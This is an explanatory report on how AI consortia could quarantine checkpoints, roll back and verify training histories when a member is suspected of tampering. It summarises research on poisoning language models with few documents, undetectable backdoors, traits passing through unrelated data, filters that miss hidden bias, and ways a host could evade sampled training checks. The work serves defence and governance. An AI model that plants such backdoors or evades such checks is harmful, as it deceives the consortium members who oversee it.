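# Checkpoint quarantine, forking rights and staged suspension in AI consortia with unresolved tampering disputes

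## A shared model and a tampering charge nobody can settle

An AI consortium is a group of states or institutions that jointly fund, train and govern one AI model. Members pool money and machines because the largest training runs cost more than most could pay alone, and they share control because none wants to depend on a system that a rival built. But any member that supplies staff, data or code could damage the model or hide something in it, and the others may never be able to prove it.

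Checkpoint quarantine, forking rights and staged suspension are rules that a consortium could adopt in advance to keep a project alive when one member is charged with tampering and the evidence neither proves the charge nor rules it out. Whether they would work is an open question. The answer depends largely on the terms of exit, because a member who can leave with a working copy of the model has less to fear from staying but also less reason to stay. No known AI consortium has run such a procedure. The available evidence comes from machine-learning experiments, written proposals for consortia, game theory, the history of splits in open-source software and blockchains, and the ways international organisations deal with members in bad standing.

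### What the members build together

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and predicts the next token. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and a large model has many billions of them. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model without anyone's permission.

Training starts from random weights. At each step the computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. If w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, the simplest version of the rule is

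w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where g(t) is the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A large run repeats this a great many times. Most of the work is pretraining, on huge amounts of general text, much of it from the public web. Post-training follows, on smaller and more carefully chosen data, and turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

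Under this rule, each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. This matters in a tampering dispute because one bad batch changes all the later updates, if only slightly, and nobody can subtract its effect afterwards.

Engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and training state at one point in a run. The training state includes the optimizer's running averages and the run's place in the data, which are needed to resume training where it stopped. Teams save checkpoints routinely because hardware fails, and restarting from one is ordinary practice. For example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran some of their experiments by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point. They could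 do this because Pythia's makers had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states.

Members of a consortium contribute data, computing power, staff and code, and each contribution gives them a way to tamper with the shared model. A member that supplies data decides part of what the model is trained on. A member that hosts the machines controls what runs on them and which logs are kept. Its engineers hold passwords, and its programmers write the pipelines that clean, shuffle and deliver the text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how the United States could protect AI systems from secret modification, lists nation-states and insiders among the main threats, and in a consortium of states, one engineer can be an insider working for a nation-state.

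### Degrading a model and planting something in it

Tampering means a secret, unauthorised change to a model, its data or its training. The aim can be either to degrade the model, which Banerjee and Aarne call "model sabotage", or to plant hidden behaviour in it, which they call "model subversion".

A degraded model is less capable than it should be, or wastes computing power. Banerjee and Aarne consider this relatively easy to notice, because developers watch performance and run benchmarks anyway. But somebody still has to work out who caused the damage and whether it was deliberate.

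Some planted behaviour is harder to detect than others. A steady political slant shows up in ordinary evaluations. A backdoor appears only in response to a particular trigger or situation, so the model looks normal in tests that don't include it. A model with what Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty uses its own judgement to serve somebody's interests, so there is no fixed trigger to look for. They judged that models did not yet have the situational awareness and agency this would take, but might soon.

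Degrading the model and planting a backdoor also suggest different motives. A degraded model hurts every member, including the one who degraded it, so it suits a member who wants the project to fail or has a better model of its own. A backdoor leaves the model useful to everyone and gives one member an extra advantage, so a suspect cannot clear itself by pointing out how much it needs the model to succeed.

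### Why a charge can stay open

Tampering with a model can take very little poisoned data. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The planted behaviour was crude. The model was meant to produce gibberish when given a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

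Adding 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of its training data. In fine-tuning too, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean data a hundredfold.

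Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they left open whether planting subtler behaviour takes more documents. In a side experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Frontier models are also far bigger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure to them is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

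Even so, the finding means that a member can no longer defend itself by saying that its share of the data was too small to matter. It also extends suspicion to people outside the consortium. Banerjee and Aarne describe how Pliny the Liberator, a lone security researcher with no position at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories that the company used to train its R1 model. He could then get the model past its safety rules. If auditors found a backdoor in a consortium's model and traced it to data that one member had delivered, that member could reply that it had collected the poisoned data from the web in good faith, and this might well be true.

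#### Faults that look like sabotage

Training runs also often fail without interference, so sabotage can easily pass for an ordinary fault. The best-documented case of sabotage is from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had fired an intern who, in its words, "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models. The company also called rumours of 8,000 affected processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024).

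Two years later the parties still disagreed about what happened. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a Chinese news report that compares the intern's version with a document by former colleagues, three of whom signed it by name. He admits to interfering manually about five times in roughly ten days, using a small program that stopped or stalled another intern's jobs, and says he did it because that intern had mistreated others. His former colleagues describe four months of disruption to two projects.

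The colleagues say that when a few of their many machines malfunctioned during those months, the team could not tell whether the cause was hardware, data, settings or code. People combed through logs, reran jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines. The faults came and went, so when a run recovered after a change, nobody could be sure that the change had fixed it. According to the document, the intern sat in on the debugging meetings. On 30 July 2024, the team happened to find altered data-loading code on one machine, and login records showed that only he and the machine's owner had been on it.

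This is one side's account, and neither ByteDance nor the intern had answered its new claims when 凤凰网 published. A court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8-million-yuan claim. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. Both sides agree that he interfered, but they disagree over whether it lasted ten days or four months. In a long training run, that determines whether one checkpoint is suspect or most of them are. ByteDance owned the machines, employed everyone involved and could read all the logs, whereas a consortium would have to ask the accused member for its records.

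Charges of crude destruction are much easier to settle, because missing files are hard to mistake for bad luck. 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026) describes a Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of his company's models and training data over 17 hours to make room for private work. In June 2026 a court upheld his sentence of five years and ten months.

#### Agreeing on the facts and not on the purpose

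A dispute between countries can persist even when the code is ordinary software that engineers can read line by line. In July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic. The warning used "backdoor" in its older computer-security sense of a hidden channel in software, and did not concern any model's weights. It alleged that certain versions could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent (The Standard, *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropics Claude Code*). Anthropic replied that the function was an anti-abuse experiment, not a backdoor (McCann, 2026, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*), and that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the tool (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back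 after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). The Chinese firm Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code.

So the dispute was largely about the function's purpose, which parties who distrust each other cannot settle by reading the code. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues more generally, from the Chinese side, that under strategic distrust governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and an accident can then set off retaliation.

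#### Backdoors that no test can find

For some models, no audit of the model itself can settle a tampering charge. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor and proved that such backdoors exist if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The definition compares two ways of producing a model, an honest procedure and a tampered one. Let D be any test that takes a model and answers 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, the gap

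| Pr[D(tampered model) = 1] − Pr[D(honest model) = 1] |

is negligible. Every practical test, in other words, flags tampered models no more often than honest ones. Nothing in the definition depends on how clever the auditor is. It limits only the auditor's computing time.

The two main theorems differ in what the auditor may see. One limits the auditor to giving the model inputs and reading its outputs. Like nearly all of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a tampered counterpart that no feasible amount of querying can distinguish from it. The construction does not hide its machinery from someone who inspects the network's internals, but without the secret key even that person cannot find an input on which the tampered model and the original differ.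 An auditor might therefore see a strange component and still have no example of bad behaviour to show.

In the other theorem, the auditor has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can still be undetectable in one kind of classifier, a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then kept fixed. The tamperer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and interferes only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, which is also the basis of much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

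The full-access theorem is the relevant one for a consortium, since members who hold the weights can inspect them. But it is too narrow to cover language models, which have many layers, all of them changed by training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether backdoors of this kind survive further training. The theorem therefore does not prove that auditors can never find a backdoor in a large language model. It does refute the general claim, which a member under suspicion will want to make, that a clean audit shows a model has no backdoor.

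A newer paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), reaches a contrary result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. It argues that a training procedure that can install a hidden rule from a set of examples is also a method for learning that rule from examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can therefore rerun the procedure and recover the rule. This means the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

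This result is encouraging, but the defender needs trigger examples to begin with, and in an unresolved dispute nobody has any. Kaneko says explicitly that the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover tampering with the random numbers or directly with the weights. An outsider who can only post text on the web may have no access to those, but a consortium member with its own staff and code in the training system could have it.

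### Four members and an alarm on day 80

A made-up example makes it easier to compare the possible responses. All of its numbers are illustrative.

Four members, A, B, C and D, start a 100-day training run that costs $10 million a day, or $1 billion in total. They save checkpoints on days 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. On day 80, after they have spent $800 million, an alarm goes off because the model is behaving abnormally. They check the records and find that a data pipeline run by B changed around day 50.

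They order audits, and the audits are inconclusive. B denies any wrongdoing. At least four stories fit what everyone knows:

- B planted something.
- B's engineers made an honest mistake.
- Someone outside the consortium poisoned data that B's pipeline then passed along.
- Nothing is wrong with the model, and the alarm was false.

The day 40 checkpoint was saved before the pipeline change, and the day 60 and day 80 checkpoints were saved after it. The timing is suggestive, but the members do not know whether the problem, if there is one, began with that change. Techniques for checking a run's training history could narrow the question if someone kept the right records.

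Meanwhile, the run costs another $10 million each day, and A, C and D have to decide whether to deploy the finished model. If they expel B, they may lose an innocent partner over a coincidence of dates, and every remaining member will see how little evidence it takes to expel one of them. If they carry on as before, they could finish a model that B controls.

Short of breaking up, they have four responses, which they can combine. They can quarantine the suspect checkpoints, keeping them for study but barring their use in deployment and further training. They can roll back, abandoning the later training and resuming from an earlier checkpoint that all four members accept. If their agreement includes a forking right, a member who has lost confidence in the others can take a usable copy of the weights and continue alone. And they can suspend B in stages, temporarily withdrawing some of its rights,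 with stated conditions for restoring them, before anyone votes on expulsion.

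## Isolating a suspect checkpoint and what was made from it

A quarantined checkpoint stays out of use but remains available for study. Deleting the file would prevent its use more reliably, but would also destroy the main evidence, including any that might clear B. Rollback is a separate decision about where training should resume, so the members can quarantine the day 80 checkpoint before they agree on that. While investigators study the suspect files, the machines could continue training from the day 40 checkpoint or do other work.

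Guidance for single organisations already puts preservation first. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) has responders copy the evidence, including the weights, before they contain an incident, and keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. Similarly, *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) bars a provider investigating a serious incident from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. That rule covers high-risk systems on the EU market, so it would probably not apply to a half-trained model, but the reasoning is still relevant. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, an early proposal posted to invite criticism, adds that people should secure the evidence quickly, before somebody's preferred explanation becomes the official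 account.

### Four levels of isolation

The members can choose how much to forbid, and what they lose varies greatly with that choice. The last column applies each level to the made-up consortium, so its figures are illustrative.

| Level | What it forbids | What members may still do | Cost on day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No deployment | Offering the model to users | Train it, copy it, learn from its outputs | Almost none before day 100, when training ends |
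| 2. No further training | Updating these weights or any copy of them | Run the model and collect its outputs | Up to $10 million a day if the machines stand idle |
| 3. No use as a teacher or data source | Training other models on its outputs, or using its code | Run tests and read the answers | Delay to any project that was waiting for its outputs |
| 4. Investigators only | All access except by named people on isolated machines | Propose tests for the investigators to run | Members can no longer check the model for themselves |

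Level 1 alone falls short of a full quarantine, and on day 80 it requires the members to give up almost nothing. Level 4 raises the question of whether B's engineers may take part. They know the pipeline best, and B is unlikely to accept findings it didn't help produce, but they would also learn what the investigators are looking for. One compromise would let B propose tests that others run.

At all four levels, if each member already has its own copy of the weights, the others canneasily check whether it is honoring the quarantine. Keeping the only copies at one site would make the quarantine enforceable, but members would have to trust whoever runs the site.

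### The descendants of the day 80 checkpoint

Suppose the members take ten days to agree on a quarantine, while their teams keep using the day 80 checkpoint. A trains a smaller model on the checkpoint's outputs. C uses it to generate a large synthetic dataset. D turns a copy into a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Engineers at several sites use it to write code for the shared data pipeline. Quarantining the original file on day 90 would not affect any of these.

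Flagged models can spread widely from public model-sharing sites. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Of these, 3,757 were named in the code of at least one open-source project. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and were used in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 running applications. Among the recurring patterns in the code that used them, the team found no sign that anyone verified where a model came from. The flags concern dangers such as files that run malicious code when opened, not behaviour learned in training, so the study is evidence about record-keeping and habits. The count of derivatives relies on tags that name a model's parent, so it will have missed any without one.

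D's reward model is the clearest case. Engineers commonly build a reward model by copying a language model and retraining it to produce a score, so D's starts with the suspect weights. Any model that D trains against those scores is also a descendant, even though it was never trained on text the checkpoint wrote. The experiments described below did not test whether a backdoor could pass through scores alone, and any answer is currently a guess.

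Code is harder to trace because it ends up outside any model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that foreign intelligence has subverted in 2028 and that its developer exposes nine months later. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and governments and companies end up rewriting years of infrastructure because nobody can tell the safe parts from the poisoned ones. Real investigators would also struggle to identify sabotaged code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI, more than 90% of which had at least one vulnerability, so a vulnerability in the pipeline code would be very weak evidence of sabotage. The paper also sorts coding agents into six levels of autonomy. At the fifth, people stop approving each step and review only the finished result. A consortium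 that works this way may have no record of which lines a given checkpoint wrote unless the software labels them automatically.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A's smaller model and C's dataset raise a stranger problem, because a dataset can carry a trait that no reader would find in it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows the original design. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it for its favourite animal. For some animals, the student names the teacher's favourite far more often than before fine-tuning,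 although the fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor the animal's name.

Cloud's team found that the trait passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that this vector also shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. On this account, a student that learns to imitate the numbers also learns the vector, which still represents "cats" if the student has the same base model. Another model represents concepts differently, so the same numbers don't pass on the trait. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was generating data, nearly all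 of the effect disappeared.

Consortium members normally start from a shared model, though this may be unusual among unrelated developers. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a plan, drawn up in Paris in May 2026, for a consortium to train one base model that each participant then adapts on its own data, so all the national versions would share an ancestor.

The follow-up most relevant to a tampering dispute is *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a backdoor can pass from one model to another through unrelated data. It fine-tuned teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, had them produce number sequences with no names and no French, and trained three students on about 90,000 of these sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15.0%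 to 38.8% between students) and on none of the others. The backdoor was much weaker than in the teachers, which answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, but it was passed on even though its trigger never appeared while the teachers were writing the data. A backdoor in the day 80 checkpoint would presumably also have been dormant while the model wrote C's dataset.

Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than text alone, and a consortium distilling its own model would have them. With text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. In a separate test of letter counting, a student from a different base model gained nothing.

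The main reason for doubt is the training method. All of the students that acquired a trait in these follow-ups learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales the change. Nief and colleagues found that the effect faded when r was too small or too large and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the background instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only under low-rank training. Dubiński and colleagues call their own results an existence proof and don't claim that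 this happens in commercial training.

On this evidence, the most worrying descendant is a light adaptation of the shared base model trained on the suspect checkpoint's outputs. A's smaller model looks safer if it began from its own random weights. A model that resumes from day 40 and then trains on text written by the day 80 checkpoint falls in between. The two share an ancestor but are 40 days of training apart, whereas the teachers in these experiments differed from their students' starting point only by an instruction, a steering vector or some fine-tuning. The experiments don't show whether the link holds after that much training.

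Testing descendants only for the suspected behaviour may not be enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which compared 30 favourite colours, students often picked up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the student's LoRA update, without the data that produced it. An investigator could try this on a descendant whose training data another member refuses to hand over.

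### Why C cannot simply clean its dataset

C will want to keep its dataset and filter out anything suspicious. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) tested how well such filtering works against a deliberately hidden bias. Their poisoned datasets looked like ordinary questions with short answers, but models trained on them became biased in favour of a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The team then tried 11 defences applied to the data, some unrealistically strong.

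None of these defences was reliable. The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. This was true even of an AI judge given a full description of the attack and its target, although similar judges caught every sample of several older attacks. Having another model reword every answer helped more, but unevenly. For GPT-4.1, the share of "name your favourite" questions answered with the United Kingdom fell only from 50% to 44%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, the share answered with Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on real poisoned samples stopped one attack in four.

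Phantom Transfer also worked between unrelated model families, which subliminal learning had not. Draganov and colleagues suggest this is because models learn shared associations of wording and framing in pretraining, though they haven't established that explanation. A different starting model therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, so A's smaller model could still be affected.

Checking the finished model helped somewhat. Direct questioning flagged every model with the plain bias, but it also flagged about 30% of clean ones and did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger. C should also be able to weaken the bias by mixing suspect text into plenty of clean text, because the bias grew with the poisoned *share* of the data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with a fixed number of documents.

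These experiments covered fine-tuning on short answers, and the team did not formally test human reviewers. Unlike a model with a dormant backdoor, the teacher was also under instruction to favour its target the whole time it wrote. The results don't show that C's dataset is contaminated, but they mean that C can't get it released by promising to filter it. It is better to record where each dataset came from and quarantine those that came from the suspect checkpoint.

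### Records, custody and cost

A consortium can trace a checkpoint's descendants only if it starts keeping records before any dispute. The simplest method is for every job that loads a checkpoint to record that checkpoint's fingerprint with whatever it produces. Investigators can then follow the links from the day 80 file to its products, and from those to theirs. The Tapestry planners discussed something close to this, with a versioned history of contributions and a way to trace checkpoints back to training data. But their plan also allows for data that stays entirely within a participant's own version, unseen by the consortium, so descendants made there would be missing from any shared register.

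The register also needs a limit on what counts as a descendant. If the checkpoint once fixed a bug in the logging software, everything that software handles is literally a descendant, and soon the whole project is too. It seems sensible to treat copies of the weights as strictly as the original, to hold back datasets built from the checkpoint's outputs and models trained on those outputs, and to release code it wrote only after independent review.

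The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same one. If all four members compute and sign the hash of each checkpoint when the run saves it, B cannot later hand investigators a cleaned-up version without everyone noticing. Logs can get the same protection if each entry's hash covers the one before it:

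h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

Altering an old entry then changes every hash that follows. A matching hash shows that a file is the one the members recorded, but they need other evidence that the file was sound when they recorded it. If only B's machines computed the first hash, B could have swapped the file beforehand.

The signed hashes should cover the data order and the random numbers as well as the weights, since one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable works by tampering with the random numbers alone. Because storage is limited, CoSAI advises organisations to decide at the design stage what they will retain. Giving each member a copy of the evidence guards against loss but leaves the accused with a working model. The members could instead encrypt the copies and split the key so that any three of the four can open them together. B could then not destroy the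 evidence, and could not use the model alone unless it had already kept an unencrypted copy.

The consortium also needs a rule for who pays for investigations. If the accused member always pays, it has a reason to hide honest mistakes, and if the accuser pays, it will keep its doubts to itself. A common fund avoids both problems but makes accusations free. The members could ask the accuser for a deposit and return it unless they find that the accusation was made in bad faith, though bad faith will rarely be provable.

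### Whether one member may trigger it alone

In CoSAI's sample assignment of roles, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise. A consortium of states has no commander above its members, so it must either put the decision to a vote or give each member the right to make it alone.

Letting a single member impose a quarantine is faster than holding a vote. In the ten days of the example, the checkpoint acquired four kinds of descendant, and a vote gives the suspect's allies time to stall. The member with the best evidence may also have obtained it from an intelligence source that can't be revealed. A quarantine is also reversible, unlike a deletion.

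The argument against letting any one member trigger a quarantine is that four nervous members will raise many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance in any month of wrongly wanting a quarantine. If one member is enough, the chance of at least one unfounded quarantine that month is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If two must agree, it drops to 1.4%. But a two-member rule also misses more real tampering. If one member has tampered, and each of the other three has a 40% chance of noticing, a single-member rule catches it 78% of the time and a two-member rule only 35%. These figures assume that members judge independently, which may not be true, since they could all be misled by the same log.

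Splitting the levels avoids much of this problem. One member could have the right to bar a suspect checkpoint from deployment and from use as a teacher for seven days, while stopping the run itself would require a second member's vote, with the accused abstaining. Training could meanwhile continue in isolation, with every new checkpoint under the same restrictions. The members may spend up to $70 million, in the illustrative figures, on training that they later abandon. That expense seems justified, because one member could then keep any tampering from spreading without having the power to stop the project.

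### An honest error, a real attack and a false alarm

Suppose first that B's pipeline change garbled some documents by accident. Investigators can use the preserved data to find and reproduce the fault, which clears B of tampering. Deleting the data would have destroyed that evidence. The model may still be damaged, and repairing it may take weeks of training, but nobody has to leave the consortium over it.

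If B did plant a backdoor, quarantine does less. It stops new descendants that pass through the shared system, but not whatever B makes on its own systems from its own copy. It also can't undo the use of the day 60 checkpoint in the weeks before the alarm. The investigation may well find nothing, and if the checkpoint automatically returns to service when the quarantine expires, B only has to wait. A quarantine the members voted for should therefore end in a decision to accept or abandon the checkpoint, and the time limit should pause whenever the accused withholds records.

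Suppose the alarm is false and C raised it because its own national model comes out next month. On day 80, C gains very little under the split rule, since the run continues and nobody was about to deploy the model anyway. On day 100, the same alarm would delay the launch by a week, and C could raise another when the first lapsed. Limiting each member to one unconfirmed alarm per run would prevent the second delay. A second member might still believe C and vote for a long quarantine, and C might be using the dispute as a pretext for leaving. The requirement that the quarantine end in a decision then helps C, because members who cannot prove the checkpoint clean may abandon it to be safe, and the false alarm alone will have set the project back by weeks.

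## Finding an earlier checkpoint that all members trust

Once the members have isolated the day 60 and day 80 checkpoints, they need an earlier one to restart from. The obvious candidate is day 40, the last checkpoint before B's pipeline changed. The pipeline was probably feeding the run before the change too, so the other members will want a better reason to trust the checkpoint than its date. B will also want one, because it has to accept the same starting point.

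Trusting a checkpoint means believing three separate things:

- The file is the one the run saved, unaltered.
- The recorded training steps produced it.
- The recorded data and code were harmless.

A perfectly preserved file can contain a backdoor, and a host can follow the training record exactly even when that record includes 250 poisoned documents. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly separate checking that a developer produced a model as it claims from checking that the declared model, data and code have the required properties.

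| Method | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes signed by all members | The file is the one the run saved | How the run made it |
| Rerunning recorded steps | The recorded data and code produced these weights | Whether the data and code were harmless |
| Comparing processors on the same input | The hardware calculated correctly | Any fault that most of the processors share |
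| Reviewing the recorded data and code | The ingredients look harmless | Poison that reviewers don't recognise |
| Comparing weight changes with known examples | The training resembled, or didn't resemble, a known kind of harmful training | Behaviour for which nobody has an example |

If reruns confirm the whole record up to day 60, they rule out that someone ran extra steps or swapped the data without recording it. They don't rule out poison that B sent through the pipeline openly, an honest mistake in the pipeline's code, an outsider's poisoned web page or a false alarm, because the reruns would match in all of these cases. A failed rerun is much more informative because it points to a particular step on a particular machine, which is better evidence than a coincidence of dates.

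### Recording each step and rerunning a sample

A training step is a calculation with known inputs. It takes the current weights, the optimizer state, a batch of data and some random numbers, and it produces new weights and a new optimizer state. Anyone with the same inputs and the same program can repeat it. A check on a member that hosts the training could work like this:

1. Before the step, the host records hashes of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
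2. The host runs the step and records hashes of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. A lottery then decides whether to check the step. The draw depends on the hashes just recorded and on a number fixed at the start of the run, so the host can neither predict it nor choose it.
4. If the lottery picks the step, a checker reruns it from the same inputs and compares the results.
5. The hashes at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so the host can't swap the weights in between.

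The lottery has to come after the host has committed itself, because a host that knew which steps the members would check could cheat on the others.

Suppose the host falsifies k steps, the members check each step independently with probability q, and a rerun always exposes a false step. The host escapes each check with probability 1 − q, so

P(catching at least one false step) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If the members check 1% of steps, they have a 1% chance of catching a single false step, a 63% chance of catching at least one if there are 100, and a 95% chance if there are 300. These chances don't depend on the length of the run, but a longer run means more steps to check.

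Under this formula, an attacker is least likely to be caught if all the tampering happens in one step. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If the host adds that many without recording them, one in each of 250 steps, a 1% check catches it 92% of the time. But those documents total only about 420,000 tokens, and a large run can process millions of tokens in a step, so the host could put them all in one step and face a 1% risk of being caught. Later training might then remove the backdoor.

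The members also have to run the lottery during training. A checker needs the exact weights and optimizer state from just before the step, and the made-up consortium saves these only every 20 days. After the alarm, investigators who wanted to examine day 50 would have to retrain from day 40, which costs about $100 million in the illustrative figures. If the members check during training, they have to keep each state only until they know the result of the draw.

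The record also needs a trustworthy starting point. Since tampered random numbers can be enough to plant a backdoor in some networks, no single member should choose the numbers that set the starting weights. Each member could instead publish the hash of a secret random number. After all four hashes are published, the members reveal their numbers and the run uses the combination. If even one member chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, the others cannot steer the result.

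Even a complete record may not settle every question, because someone may have designed the data and code to make a partial rerun misleading. Baker and colleagues list recognising such data and code as an open problem.

### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A training step contains a vast number of such sums, and a processor splits each one among many units working in parallel. Different chips split the sums differently, and different software versions can do so even on the same chip. The resulting discrepancy is tiny after one step, but it can grow over a long rerun because each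 step starts from the result of the last one.

An honest rerun on another kind of chip will almost certainly produce a different hash, because the weights will differ slightly and changing even one weight changes the whole hash. The hash still commits the host to what it reported, but the checker has to compare the weights themselves and allow for a small difference.

To set that tolerance, the members can rerun honest steps many times, measure how far apart the results fall, and choose a threshold that nearly all of them pass. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi et al., 2025) sets its threshold from a quantile of such distances. Suppose 99.9% of honest reruns pass. After 1,000 checks of an honest host, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. A single mismatch is therefore weak grounds for an accusation, but it is reason enough to rerun the step on a third member's machines.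 A looser threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also let a dishonest host change the weights at every step by an amount small enough to pass as rounding error.

A better approach is to reduce the noise by rerunning training on matching hardware. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) repeated the beginning of a small training run on the same hardware and got bit-for-bit identical results. Members in different countries may not own the same chips, but they could build one small cluster that matches the host's machines. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that rival parties can physically secure together. A cluster that reruns only 1% of steps needs a small fraction of the host's computing power.

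### Methods for checking a training history

The idea goes back at least to proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and others proposed in 2021. The trainer keeps its checkpoints and a full record of the training, and a verifier later reruns selected stretches to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. According to Seddik and colleagues, this takes too much computation for large language models and is ineffective against small changes to the weights, which may be all that a backdoor needs. Newer methods try to check more often while rerunning less of the training.

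#### Rerunning only the last layers

Seddik and colleagues' Proof-of-Training-Steps method saves computation by retraining only part of the model. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, freezes the early layers, and updates the final layer or the last few. It then measures how far its updated layers are from the trainer's. The check took as little as a third of the time needed for a full training step.

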